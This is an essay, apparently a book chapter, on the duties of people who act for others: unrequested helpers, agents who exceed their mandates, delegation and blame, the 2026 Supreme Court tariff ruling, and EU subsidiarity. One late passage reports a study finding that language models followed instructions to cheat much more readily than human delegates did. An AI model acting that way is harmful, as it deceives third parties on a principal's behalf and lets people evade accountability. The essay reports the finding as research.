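An intervener's duties should arise more easily than his claims. Suppose Tomas rents Ines's house to tourists while she is away and keeps the money. He had no right to do it, so he can hardly claim a helper's expenses. But if his duties also depended on a right to intervene, he could escape the duty to account by pointing out that he had no such right. Jansen argues that people need more protection against selfish interveners than against well-meaning friends. During the twentieth century, German and French writers often made both the duties and the claims depend on a justified intervention, but he reports that this scheme didn't prevail anywhere because it left people unprotected against unjustified interventions.

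The responsibility condition needs the same asymmetry. A person who interferes in another's domain becomes accountable for what he does there but does not gain the right to make decisions about it.

### Who pays the 800?

Under German law, Ines has to reimburse Tomas. LawEuro's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation* gives sections 677 to 687 of the Civil Code in English. Section 677 requires a helper to act as the owner's interests require, in view of her real or presumed will. Section 681 requires him to notify her as soon as he can and, unless delay is dangerous, to wait for her decision. Section 683 lets him recover his expenses if stepping in was in her interest and in line with her will. Ines has left no instructions about the roof, and almost any owner would want to keep the rain out, so Tomas can recover his 800.

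The lightning makes no difference in German law either. According to teaching notes from the University of Cologne, whether an expense was necessary depends on how things looked beforehand, and Rüfner, in *Gesetzliche Schuldverhältnisse (3)*, includes spending that turns out to be useless. If Tomas makes a mistake in the hurry, section 680 makes him liable only for intent or gross negligence, because he was warding off danger. This resembles Labeo's indulgence towards affectionate friends.

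Under section 1035 of Austria's Civil Code of 1811, a person generally may not interfere in another's business without authority from a contract, a court or a statute, and if he does, he is liable for all the consequences. Section 1036 makes an exception for averting imminent damage. The helper recovers what he necessarily and suitably spent, even if the effort failed through no fault of his own, so Tomas gets his 800 in Austria too.

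The Austrian ban matters more if there is no storm. Suppose Ines's roof is worn but sound, and Tomas has it replaced because a good roofer happens to be working in the street. Under section 1037, he must ask her first. If he doesn't, he can recover his costs only if the work was clearly and predominantly to her advantage. This rule follows the responsibility condition closely, except that a big enough benefit can make up for missing permission.

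English law probably doesn't entitle Tomas to any money. The leading case is *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Company* (1886), in which a man with an interest in a mortgaged life insurance policy paid a premium that kept the policy in force. He later claimed the premium back from the proceeds, ahead of the lender, and the Court of Appeal refused. Lord Justice Bowen said that preserving another's property does not by itself create a duty to repay, because "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". Even if Ines comes home and promises Tomas the 800, he generally can't enforce the promise, since English courts don't treat a favour already done as something given in exchange for a later promise.

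The man in *Falcke* was protecting his own investment, so the case is a weak test of how judges should treat an unselfish neighbour in an emergency. But Bowen's words also covered such a neighbour, with an exception for salvage, the reward for saving ships and cargo at sea. Aitken, in *Negotiorum Gestio and the Common Law*, adds bills of exchange, the emergency powers of ships' masters and the cost of burying the dead. He argues that only history connects these exceptions. They came from the Admiralty and church courts, whose judges had trained in Roman law. In the 1980s the English courts refused salvage to the rescuers of a vessel called the *Goring* because they had saved it in non-tidal water, outside the old Admiralty jurisdiction, which seems a poor reason to reject a rescuer's claim.

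Aitken concludes that judges can't add to the list. Sheehan (2008), in *Negotiorum Gestio*, disagrees. He argues that the habit of calling interveners "officious" gives a misleading picture of English law. In his view, English law has a version of the Roman institution, which lets interveners recover their expenses and gives them a defence to intentional wrongs such as trespass, though not to negligence. If he is right, Tomas may have a claim.

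Under English law, someone in Tomas's position can probably send the roofer up without committing a wrong, but may have to pay him out of his own pocket. In *In re F* (1989), a case about sterilising a woman who could not consent, Lord Goff held that necessity justifies acting for another person only when it is impracticable to communicate with them and the helper does what a reasonable person would do in their best interests. He ruled out officious intervention, meaning intervention when a more appropriate person is available and willing, or against the known wishes of someone capable of forming them rationally.

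Bowen's worry is strong where the work is useful but not urgent, because nobody should have to pay for a conservatory they didn't ask for. It is weaker in an emergency, because Ines would almost certainly have agreed if Tomas could have reached her. Jansen describes an economic version of this argument, in which the law supplies the contract that the parties would have made if they had been able to bargain. If Ines has a cousin who would have fixed the tiles for 300, that affects how much Tomas should get back, and courts can deal with it through the German and Austrian tests of necessary spending.

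Several European courts began awarding professional helpers pay for their time, but French and German judges later became more restrictive. Jansen attributes this change to unwanted medical services and to people who searched for the heirs of the dead without being asked. If helpers can make a living this way, some will look for other people's affairs to manage.

### An owner who refuses or gives up

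Suppose that Ines told Tomas last summer to leave her roof alone, whatever happened. In Germany her stated will overrides what a sensible owner would want, so Tomas cannot recover his expenses under section 683. He may still recover something under section 684 if the repair has left her better off, although German courts are wary of making people pay for benefits they did not want. Section 678 also makes a helper who should have known that he was unwelcome liable for any damage his intervention causes, even if he was careful, so Tomas pays if the roofer puts a foot through a skylight. Pomponius's maxim, on the reading suggested earlier, leads to much the same result.

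Austrian law is harsher. Under section 1040, a person who acts against the owner's valid prohibition must pay for her losses and cannot recover what he spent, though he can keep anything he can physically take back. Tomas could take back his tarpaulin but would lose the 800 he spent.

Ines may refuse repairs if the rain would damage only her own house. But if her loose tiles hang over a pavement, she has a duty to the people walking underneath, and it is in the public interest that somebody fulfils it in time. Her refusal then has no effect under section 679 of the German code, and Tomas can recover his costs under section 683.

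The abandoned house is a harder case because Tomas may have no way of knowing that the owner has given it up. Say Ines signed a contract in March to have the house demolished in May, and he fixes the roof in April. Under the German rules, the repair was not in her interest, so he can't claim under section 683. She also has no gain to return to him, because the house is coming down. He doesn't owe her damages unless he should have realised that she didn't want the work. In Austria, his claim under section 1036 would probably fail too, because there is little need to prevent a leak in a house that is about to be demolished. Tomas therefore loses the 800 even though he behaved well, and Ulpian would have decided the same. Otherwise Ines would have to pay for his mistake about her plans.

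### Starting to help

A stranger in a common-law country usually has no duty to begin helping, but once he begins he must take reasonable care. A New York court explained one reason in *Zelenko v Gimbel Brothers* (1935). A customer fell ill in a department store, and the staff left her in the store's infirmary for six hours without medical care. The store had no duty to help her, but the court reasoned that if it had done nothing, some bystander would surely have called an ambulance. By moving her out of sight, the staff had kept other people from helping.

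Ulpian discussed a man who took charge of an absent person's business but attended to only part of it, while somebody else held back because he had taken charge. Ulpian thought the helper should be liable for what he neglected as well as for what he did.

English judges apply the rule narrowly. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a driver skidded on black ice, called the emergency services and began signalling to other motorists to slow down. He stopped when the police arrived. The officers put out a warning sign and cleared the debris, then removed the sign and left the ice untreated. Soon afterwards two cars collided there, killing both drivers. The Supreme Court rejected a claim by one driver's widow because the police had left the road no more dangerous than they found it. It accepted that a person who deters another helper, and knows or ought to know this,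 must take reasonable steps to provide the help himself. But nothing in the claim showed that the officers knew, or ought to have known, what the first driver had been doing.

The same reasoning applies to a roof. If Tomas tells Ines's sister that he will see to the tiles and then forgets, he may well be liable for the water damage, because she would otherwise have called a builder. He would not have been liable if he had not said he would do it.

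Acting can thus create responsibility, though Tomas's duty is only to do properly what he started. The jurist Paulus similarly held that if the person being helped dies, the helper must finish what he has begun but need not begin anything new.

Critics can fairly complain that, under the rule, a person who stops to help risks liability, while someone who walks past does not. Section 680 reduces this problem by lowering the standard of care in emergencies. American states have passed Good Samaritan laws for the same reason.

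### Strangers in danger

The law on unrequested help developed around money and property, and it deals less well with help given to people. Brown (2022), in *Preserving Life and Limb*, imagines someone taking a hopelessly drunk friend home in a taxi, finding the keys in the friend's pocket and putting the friend to bed. Scots law lets a person who usefully manages the affairs of someone absent or incapable recover the cost, and protects him from being sued for the interference if he reasonably believed the other would have consented. Scottish courts have not so far extended this to saving life or health, so a neighbour's legal position is clearer if he mends Ines's roof than if he helps her when she is unconscious. Brown thinks the courts should extend it, partly because doing so would explain why doctors may treat unconscious patients.

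Moral philosophers have usually started with the person in danger. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He says he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. He takes this to follow from the general principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He adds that neither the child's distance nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference. If he is right, people in rich countries ought to give far more than they do to famine victims.

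Singer considered a reply close to the overview condition, that we may be better placed to judge what people nearby need, so there might be a practical reason to help the local poor first. He thought fast communication and transport had removed most of this excuse, because aid workers on the spot can direct a distant donor's money. His answer is reasonable for money, if the aid workers are competent and the donor listens to them, but it doesn't show that the donor can run the relief effort from a distance.

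Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) tries to explain duties to friends, family and strangers in the same way. Goodin argues that special duties come from vulnerability, and not, as most people suppose, from promises or voluntarily taking on a role. If one person's interests depend on what another does, the second has a special responsibility to protect those interests, which grows with the dependence. On this view, the responsibility at the pond falls to the passer-by. Where people depend on a group, its members have to organise a scheme that will protect them.

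Vulnerability alone doesn't settle who should act when several people could. Goodin addressed this in a 1988 article, "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" If a hundred people on a beach all swim out to one drowning man, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty is a way of carrying out a duty everyone already had. If he fails to act, his job doesn't excuse the others from helping.

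German law makes some failures to help a criminal offence. Section 323c of the Criminal Code covers accidents and situations of common danger or need. Anyone who fails to help when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them faces a fine or up to a year in prison. The law doesn't require them to run a substantial risk or neglect other important duties. In 2016 a man in his eighties collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen, and several customers walked around him to use the cash machines before one called for help. He later died. A court fined three of the customers, rejecting their claim that they had taken him for a homeless man asleep. They could have met their duty by calling an ambulance, so that people trained to deal with the emergency could take over.

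### When an emergency creates a domain

The responsibility condition is worth keeping only if it permits Tomas's repair and the rescue at the pond. If everyone who can help were responsible for helping, the condition would permit both, but, as with Wenger's principle, it would then forbid nothing.

Legal rules suggest a narrower exception. A helper gains a temporary domain if serious harm is close, the person in charge cannot deal with it or be reached in time, nobody with a better claim is ready to act, and nobody entitled to refuse the help has refused it. This domain covers only what the emergency requires, and it ends when the owner or a more suitable person can take over. The helper must then account for what he did.

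These limits depend on facts about other people as well as on the helper's own powers, so the condition still forbids a good deal. Tomas may fix the loose tiles, but he may not modernise the roof, let the house to tourists or ignore Ines's instructions about her own bedroom. A strong swimmer should stay out of the way while the lifeguard is doing his job. The keeper of the hat remains a doubtful case, because the marquis was cold but not in much danger, and somebody could have woken him.

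The duty to notify the owner also helps Tomas meet the overview condition. He can see the tiles, but he knows nothing about Ines's plans or her insurance, so if there is time, he should ask her first. If there isn't, his partial picture may be the best one available before the rain starts. These safeguards can still fail when someone exaggerates the emergency, and people who want to interfere often believe their own exaggerations.

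Singer's distant strangers are a harder case for the exception. Their governments may be present and able to act, but unwilling. If that were enough to create a domain, a wealthy person would acquire one wherever officials had failed, and could end up with the programme of universal control that worried Hoffman. But on the control reading, a donor needs no special domain to give money or food to people who are free to refuse it, because he isn't trying to control their affairs. He needs one only if he starts to override the people he is helping, for example by moving a village against its will. The responsibility condition doesn't settle whether he has a duty to give.

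## Exceeding a mandate and passing on blame

Unlike Tomas, who had no instructions about the roof, a representative has instructions and may exceed them while trying to be useful. For example, Petra asks Ruben to buy a field for her and to pay at most 100. Ruben pays 120, then offers her the field for 100 and is willing to bear the other 20 himself. The Roman jurists argued about whether the buyer has to accept the field in a case like this.

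In the first and second centuries CE, many leading jurists belonged to one of two schools, the Sabinians and the Proculians. Gaius gives the Sabinian answer in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a second-century textbook. Ruben can claim nothing from Petra, even if he is ready to hand over the field for the 100 she set. If he had paid 80, he could have claimed the 80, because an instruction to buy for 100 implies an instruction to buy for less if possible. The Proculians would let him claim up to 100 when he pays more than 100. Justinian's textbook of 533 reports both answers and calls the Proculian one kinder.

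### Why not pay him the 100?

The Proculian answer looks like common sense, since Petra wanted the field for 100 and can now have it for 100. In *Excess of Mandate and the Alleged Strictness of the Sabinians*, Kacprzak (2017) thinks this was probably the Proculians' own reason, and that they would have seen a refusal by Petra as a kind of bad faith.

The jurist Paulus recorded the Sabinian reason in the *Digest* (17.1.3.2). If Ruben had paid 120 and decided to keep the field, Petra could not have made him hand it over, so it is unfair that he can make her take it. Suppose the field turns out to flood and is now worth only 90. Under the Proculian rule, Ruben passes it to Petra for 100, so he loses 20 and she loses 10. If the field turns out to contain gravel and is worth 150, he keeps it and makes 30. He can therefore keep a good field and pass a bad one to Petra. Under the Sabinian rule,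 he keeps the field either way and takes the whole loss or gain.

Ruben doesn't always have this choice. Gaius says that if a representative could have carried out the mandate and didn't, the principal can claim what she lost. So if the owner would have sold for 100, Ruben had to buy the field for Petra at that price. As Kacprzak reads the rule, Ruben was free to buy for himself only if the owner wouldn't sell for 100.

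Most modern scholars find the Sabinians harsh, and several have tried to explain this by Roman ideas about friendship. Kacprzak thinks it needs no such explanation. A mandate lasted only as long as the principal wanted it, and Petra never wanted anyone to pay 120. She might also feel awkward about giving a friend less than he had spent, since other people could accuse her of profiting at his expense. The Proculian rule also has a practical problem. Suppose Ruben bought a horse for 120 and it died on the way home through no fault of his. He claims 100, but nobody can tell whether he would have offered Petra a living horse at that price.

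These are good arguments against a Ruben who changes his mind when he sees the flood, but they are hard on one who meant from the start to give Petra the 20. Even he, though, could have avoided the trouble by asking her first. Roman law already expected a representative who couldn't carry out his task to tell the principal as soon as he could, so that she could find somebody else or do it herself. Given that duty, the Sabinian rule seems better, at least where the representative can reach the principal.

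Paulus put the general point more strongly, holding that a representative who exceeds his mandate has done something other than what he was asked to do. If Petra asks Ruben to buy Seius's house and he buys Titius's instead, he has not carried out her mandate, even though Titius's house cost less.

### When the seller wants her money

In Rome, Ruben would have bought the field in his own name. The seller could have demanded the price from him, and any dispute over his mandate would have been between him and Petra alone. A modern representative usually signs in the principal's name, so the seller may also have a claim against the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) summarises the American rules on this. It was written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and courts often follow it although it is not a statute.

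Suppose Ruben signs a contract in Petra's name to buy the field from Sofia for 120. Before anyone pays, a survey shows that the field floods and is worth 90, so someone will lose 30.

Under the Restatement, Ruben has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes Petra wants, based on what she has conveyed to him. If he had signed for 100, she would owe Sofia 100 for a field worth 90 and bear the loss of 10. She would also have to repay what he spent on the errand, a duty that Boise State's *What is the law of "agency", and why does it matter?* illustrates with an expense account. If Petra had said "around 100", Ruben would have had some discretion over the price. According to Boise State, a representative who interprets unclear instructions reasonably is not liable if the principal later disowns the result. But "at most 100" is clear, so he had no actual authority to sign for 120.

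Sofia may not have known that. Many American states require written authority for a land deal, so suppose Petra had sent her a signed letter saying that Ruben was buying land for Petra, without mentioning a limit. Ruben then has apparent authority, which exists when the other side reasonably believes that a representative may act and that belief can be traced to something the principal did. Petra has to pay the 120. This is fair to Sofia because she had no way of seeing the limit, and Petra could have put it in the letter. If Sofia had relied only on Ruben's assurances, Petra would owe her nothing.

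Petra is down 30 and can claim compensation from Ruben for breaking her instructions. How much she gets should depend on what would have happened if he had obeyed. If Sofia would have sold for 100, Petra would have paid 100 for the wet field anyway, so Ruben owes her only the extra 20. That leaves him down 20 and her down 10, which is how the Proculians would have divided the loss. If Sofia would never have taken less than 120, Ruben would have come home without a field if he had obeyed. His disobedience has therefore cost Petra the whole 30, and compensating her leaves him where the Sabinians would have left him. In either case, Petra loses more if Ruben can't pay.

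Apparent authority complicates the responsibility condition. Ruben had no right to spend 120 of Petra's money, yet Sofia may treat his decision as settled. To protect herself fully, a principal therefore has to tell both her representative and the people he deals with where his domain ends.

Now suppose Petra never wrote to Sofia. The contract doesn't bind Petra, but she may want the field anyway, perhaps because it adjoins her garden. She can ratify the purchase by approving it afterwards. The law then treats Ruben as if he had been authorised all along, so she owes Sofia 120. If she knew about the price and the flooding when she ratified, she chose to take the loss of 30 and normally can't complain to Ruben about it.

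Ratification has limits that protect the other people involved. Petra must accept the whole contract, so she can't take the field and pay only 100 of the price. She must also ratify before Sofia withdraws. She can approve by conduct as well as in words, for example by fencing the field, but her approval generally doesn't bind her if she doesn't know the important facts. Ruben must also have been acting for her, so she can't ratify the purchase if he bought the field for himself.

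If Petra refuses, Sofia has lost a sale at 120 and still owns a field worth 90. Ruben has to pay her the difference of 30. A person who signs for somebody else implicitly promises that he has the power to do so, and he is liable on that promise even if he was honestly mistaken. In the leading English case, *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent agreed to let a farm for twelve and a half years, wrongly but sincerely believing that the owner had authorised it. The tenant recovered his losses from the agent's estate. Ruben would avoid liability only if he had told Sofia that he was not vouching for his authority, or if she knew that he had none. She would then bear the loss, because she took the risk knowingly.

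Finally, suppose Ruben is busy and sends his cousin Vera to do the bargaining. Under an old maxim, a delegate cannot delegate. The Restatement is a little more flexible and lets a representative appoint another if the principal has authorised the appointment or led others to believe so. Permission is easier to infer for routine work, such as delivering the papers, than for deciding what the field is worth, since Petra presumably picked Ruben for his judgement.

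If Ruben had permission to delegate, Vera can bind Petra up to the limit of 100, and Ruben must answer to Petra for what Vera does. So if Vera carelessly pays 100 when Sofia was asking 85, Petra pays Sofia the 100 and can claim the 15 from Ruben. If he had no permission, and Petra had given Sofia no reason to think otherwise, Vera's signature doesn't bind Petra even at 100. Vera then owes Sofia the 10 Sofia lost on the sale, and Vera will want it back from her cousin. Delegating further makes Vera answerable to Ruben, but Ruben still has to answer to Petra.

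### A mandate to regulate imports

Governments also argue about mandates. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, which includes the power to set tariffs. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs of his own under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This 1977 law lets a president take certain measures against an unusual foreign threat after declaring a national emergency, including to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

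Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and over trade deficits. He put tariffs of 25 per cent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued in two cases.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion. The government had conceded that a president has no power of his own to set tariffs in peacetime, so the case depended entirely on what power Congress had delegated.

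All six agreed about the wording. The Act lists nine things a president may do, such as investigate, block and prohibit, but taxing is not one of them. The government couldn't name any other statute where a power to regulate includes a power to tax. It accepted, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of shares but may not tax it. The Act also covers exports in the same phrase as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

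The government argued in part that IEEPA lets a president compel or prohibit imports, so it must also let him impose a tariff, which is milder than a ban. The Sabinians reasoned similarly when they said that an instruction to buy for 100 covers buying for 80. The Supreme Court answered that tariffs differ in kind from the listed powers because they raise revenue from importers at home. This is like Paulus's example of the two houses, where buying the wrong house did not fulfil the instruction even if it cost less. The Court seems right, because a ban raises no money, while the power to tax any product at any rate gives a president a source of revenue that Congress never approved.

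The six justices disagreed about how suspicious to be of claims to large powers. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government must show clear permission from Congress before it uses an extraordinary power. They noted that when Congress delegates the power to impose tariffs, it names them and sets strict limits, such as a 15 per cent ceiling and a 150-day limit in one statute. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in almost fifty years. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Gorsuch found this hard to reconcile with their past votes, noting that Kagan and Sotomayor had once read a law about safe working conditions as permitting a vaccine mandate for 84 million people.

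Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, and their position had some historical support. In 1975 a specialised appeals court upheld President Nixon's temporary import surcharge under the same words in an older law, and Congress reused those words in IEEPA two years later. The majority thought that a single, expressly limited ruling could not have given the words a settled meaning.

The analogy with Ruben is limited, since voters choose the president and he has powers of his own in foreign affairs. But the differences partly favour a narrow reading of the delegation. Petra can end Ruben's mandate with a telephone call, whereas Roberts observed that Congress would need a veto-proof majority to end an emergency that a president wants to keep. Congress can therefore correct too narrow a reading more easily than too broad a one, because the president will gladly sign a broader delegation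 but may veto a bill that takes the power back, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses.

Roberts, writing at this point for three justices, claimed no special competence in economics or foreign affairs. The president may well have known more than the judges about the negotiations his tariffs were meant to influence. But the overview condition could not have helped him much, because a better view of the situation was a reason for Congress to give him the power, and the court had to decide whether Congress had done so.

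Howe (2026) reports in *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* that the Court did not say whether or how importers should get back the money they had paid, which was more than $200 billion by one estimate. Kavanaugh warned that the government might have to refund billions to importers who had already passed the cost on. If so, customers who had no part in the case would still bear some of the loss.

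### Answering for what one cannot do

Henri Fayol, a French engineer who ran a large mining company, thought authority and responsibility should go together. He made this one of his fourteen principles of management in *Administration industrielle et générale* (1916). By responsibility he meant mainly the rewards and penalties that follow from using power, which is closer to accountability. He remarked that people seek authority about as eagerly as they avoid responsibility. Later management writers turned his principle into a rule of parity, under which a person's accountability should match their authority.

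The parity rule explains one reason why representatives exceed their mandates. Suppose Petra employs Ruben and tells him that he will lose his bonus unless she owns the field by Friday. His limit is still 100 and Sofia is still asking 120. He is accountable for a result he has no authority to bring about, and his best chance of keeping the bonus is to break the limit. Under the rule, Petra should either raise the limit or stop blaming him for failing to buy the field. Han Fei's ruler broke the rule in the opposite way, because he had authority but answered to nobody.

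In "Designing High-Performance Jobs" (2005), Robert Simons of Harvard Business School argues that it can be useful to make managers accountable for more than they control, and describes companies that do so deliberately. A manager may have to answer for customer satisfaction, for instance, while other departments handle deliveries and repairs. She can't give those departments orders, so she has to persuade them or think of something new. Simons calls the difference between her accountability and her control an entrepreneurial gap. If companies closed it, each manager could meet her own targets even while customers' parcels went unsent because two departments each thought the other was responsible.

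The objection is good where persuasion can work. It is also compatible with the control reading, since the manager only argues with the repair department. Simons adds that such jobs need enough influence over colleagues, and enough support from them, to make up for the missing control. Ruben has neither if Petra won't answer the phone and Sofia won't change the price. Companies often leave a gap, but that doesn't prove that it improves their results.

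People under enough pressure to meet a target they cannot reach honestly may cheat. Wells Fargo, an American bank, set sales targets that many of its branch staff found they could not reach by honest selling, and employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. When regulators fined the bank in 2016, it had already dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking the rules in this way, though their superiors had set the targets.

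### Who gets the blame

In law, Ruben remains accountable when he sends Vera. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested in "Shifting the Blame" (2012) whether people judge the same way. Participants played in groups of four, with twenty points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split, which gave everyone five points, or an unfair one, which gave A and B nine points each and the two receivers one point each. A could also hand the choice to B, who could then pick either split. Afterwards, one of the receivers could spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

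When A chose the unfair split directly, the receivers punished mainly A. When A delegated and B chose it, they punished mainly B, although A received the same nine points and could have guaranteed a fair result. Players in A's role seem to have expected this, since 55 per cent of them delegated when receivers could punish, compared with only 17 per cent in a version without punishment.

It is reasonable to blame B, who could have chosen the fair split and didn't. Letting A off so lightly is harder to defend, because A chose to give B the decision. Both can be fully to blame, like the two sleeping guards, but receivers have a limited number of points to take away, so to take more from B they must take fewer from A. The experiment may therefore make blame look more like a fixed quantity than it is.

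In "Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary" (2013), Regina Oexl and Zachary Grossman tested a version in which the second player could choose only between unfair splits. Delegating therefore ruled out a fair result, which removed the best excuse for blaming the delegate. Receivers still punished the first player less for delegating than for choosing unfairly in person, and they punished the powerless second player more. The receivers seem to be making a mistake, because they blame the person who had no fair option and spare the one who took the fair option away. Under the parity rule, they would blame the first player and spare the second.

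Delegating can also make it easier to ask for something dishonest. "Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour", by Nils Köbis and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), reports thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and reporting a higher number earned them more money. Some reported the number themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

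About 95 per cent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. When participants had to write explicit rules for which number the machine should report for each roll, about 75 per cent stayed honest. When they instead picked a set of earlier players' reports for the machine to learn from, about half did. With the vaguest method, a dial that ran from maximising accuracy to maximising profit, only 12 to 16 per cent asked for full honesty. The pattern was much the same whether participants had to use the machine or could choose to.

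A likely explanation is that a person who writes "if I roll a two, report a six" has to confront the lie, while a person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. Some participants may also have taken the profit setting as permission, since the researchers had provided it. Either way, the vague instruction makes it hard to hold anyone to account afterwards. A principal who asked only for more profit can say that she never asked for a lie, and the machine cannot be penalised by losing a bonus, as an employee could.

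In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human representatives or language models. The models were much more likely than the people to follow an instruction to cheat as much as possible. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The human results still matter for delegation in general, because a representative who refuses gives the principal a chance to reconsider.

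Bartling and Fischbacher studied how injured people assign blame when a delegate could have chosen a better outcome. Köbis and colleagues studied what people will request when they are unlikely to be punished and any loss falls only on the research budget. Neither study shows what Petra would do about a field that costs a year's income, or how often she would trust Ruben again. People who deal with each other for years can learn who repeatedly benefits from a subordinate's misconduct. They can also investigate, which the receivers didn't need to do because the experimenters had told them who chose what.

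Larger stakes could make managers either more or less likely to pass on blame. A manager with more to lose has a stronger motive to let somebody else sign, but the people she harms have a stronger motive to find out who gave the orders. At Wells Fargo the branch staff lost their jobs first, but John Stumpf, the chief executive, resigned in October 2016 after senators questioned him in public. In 2020 he agreed to pay a $17.5 million fine and accepted a lifetime ban from banking.

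## Local knowledge or an overview: the European Union's subsidiarity rule

Petra sent Ruben to buy the field because he could go and look at it, and she set a limit because the money was hers. Governments face a similar choice when they decide how much to leave to people closer to the problem. The European Union has a written rule for this, called subsidiarity. Under the rule, the Union should act only where its member states can't do a job well enough and the Union can do it better.

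The rule uses both conditions. Like the responsibility condition, it gives each level of government a domain and bars the others from it, but the boundary depends partly on which level has the reach and overview to do the job. It is not always obvious which level that is, because people who know a place well often know little about how their decisions affect other places.

### From an encyclical to a treaty

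Subsidiarity comes from Catholic social teaching. In *Quadragesimo anno* (1931), a letter about the economy, Pope Pius XI wrote that it is gravely wrong to take from individuals what they can accomplish by their own efforts and give it to the community, and also unjust to give a larger association what smaller ones can do. The Latin word *subsidium* means help, and Pius thought larger bodies should help the members of society and never absorb them.

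Pius thought the state would gain from this too. He believed that individualism had nearly destroyed the associations that once stood between individuals and the state, and that the state was overwhelmed by the tasks it had taken over from them. If it left lesser matters to smaller groups, it would have more strength for the work that only it could do. He also conceded that, because conditions had changed, only large associations could now do many things that small ones used to do.

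His test is whether the smaller body can do the job. A parish that runs an adequate school should keep it, even if the ministry would run a better one.

Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union sets two tests for Union action outside the fields where only the Union may legislate, such as customs duties. First, the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim of the proposed action, whether nationally, regionally or locally. Second, the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. Both tests must be met, so the states keep a matter if they handle it adequately, even if the Union would do it better, and also if they are failing but the Union would do no better.

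The overview condition alone would favour action by the Union whenever it had a better overview than the member states. The treaty's first test prevents this by leaving a matter to a state that handles it well enough, just as the responsibility condition leaves the choice of date to Dana even if a colleague might choose a slightly better one.

"Scale" and "effects" are different reasons for acting centrally, and the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) has an example of each. The example of scale is a large space programme, which a single country cannot afford. The example of effects is an information system for river traffic. More than 75 per cent of inland shipping in the Union crosses a border, so a country that designs its own system creates difficulties for boat crews from other countries.

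The legal scholar Gareth Davies criticised the rule in "Subsidiarity: The Wrong Idea, in the Wrong Place, at the Wrong Time" (2006). He argued that applying it means accepting the Union's aim and deciding only who can best achieve it. Suppose the aim is to have identical rules for river traffic across the Union. No state can achieve that alone, so the proposal passes both tests before anyone has asked why the rules must be identical. The rule also leaves out the other interests a state might have to sacrifice to that aim.

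This is a good objection to the tests, but officials can reduce the problem by stating the aim in terms that people on the rivers would recognise, such as fewer delays at borders. The European Commission (2026) has told the European Parliament that its impact assessments examine whether a problem varies between the national, regional and local levels. This is useful as long as the Commission is willing to drop a proposal when it finds that the problem does vary.

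The treaty also protects less than Pius wanted, because Article 5(3) restrains only the Union. A national government that took over every parish school would violate his principle without breaking the treaty.

### How a parliament objects

National parliaments can object before a proposal becomes law. The European Union's *Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (2016) contains the current text of the procedure, which began in 2009. The Commission, which proposes most EU laws, must send its drafts to the national parliaments and explain why the Union can achieve the aim better, with figures where possible. Any parliament, or either chamber of one, then has eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why the draft breaches subsidiarity.

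Each national parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if it has two, so the 27 member states have 54 votes. Objections representing at least a third of the votes, currently 18, trigger a "yellow card". For drafts on police cooperation and criminal justice, the threshold is a quarter, currently 14. The Commission must then review its draft, but it may keep, change or withdraw it as long as it gives reasons.

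An "orange card" requires a majority, currently 28 votes, and applies only to laws that the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) pass jointly by the ordinary procedure. If the Commission keeps its draft, it must defend the draft to both. Either can then reject it, the Council by 55 per cent of its members or the Parliament by a majority of the votes cast.

Neither card is a veto. The national parliaments argue about a decision but leave it to others, so on the control reading they are behaving properly. The weak point is that the Commission judges its own proposal after a yellow card. A parliament that still disagrees can ask its government to take the case to the Court of Justice, if national law allows it. France's National Assembly was the first chamber to do this, in 2024, against a law on managing asylum and migration.

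Parliaments may use the procedure only to object to the level at which a decision would be made. In 2024 the EU's General Court confirmed that the protocol gives them no role in judging proportionality, which is whether a measure goes further than its aim requires. A parliament that simply thinks a proposal is unwise has to say so in some other way, or present its complaint as one about subsidiarity.

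### Three yellow cards

The European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism* lists three yellow cards and no orange ones. The vote totals differ because Croatia joined the Union in 2013 and the United Kingdom had not yet left.

| Year | Subject of the proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Right to strike | 19 of 54 | 18 | Commission withdrew it |
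| 2013 | European prosecutor | 18 of 56 | 14 | Commission kept it; 20 states went ahead in 2017 |
| 2016 | Posted workers | 22 of 56 | 19 | Commission kept it; it became law in 2018 |

The 2012 proposal followed two Court of Justice rulings that strikes and blockades could unlawfully restrict companies' freedom to do business across borders. The Commission wanted a regulation stating that neither the right to strike nor this freedom took priority over the other. After the yellow card, the Commission denied any breach of subsidiarity but withdrew the proposal because it was unlikely to win enough support from governments and the European Parliament. The objections may still have contributed to the withdrawal by helping to show how unpopular the proposal was.

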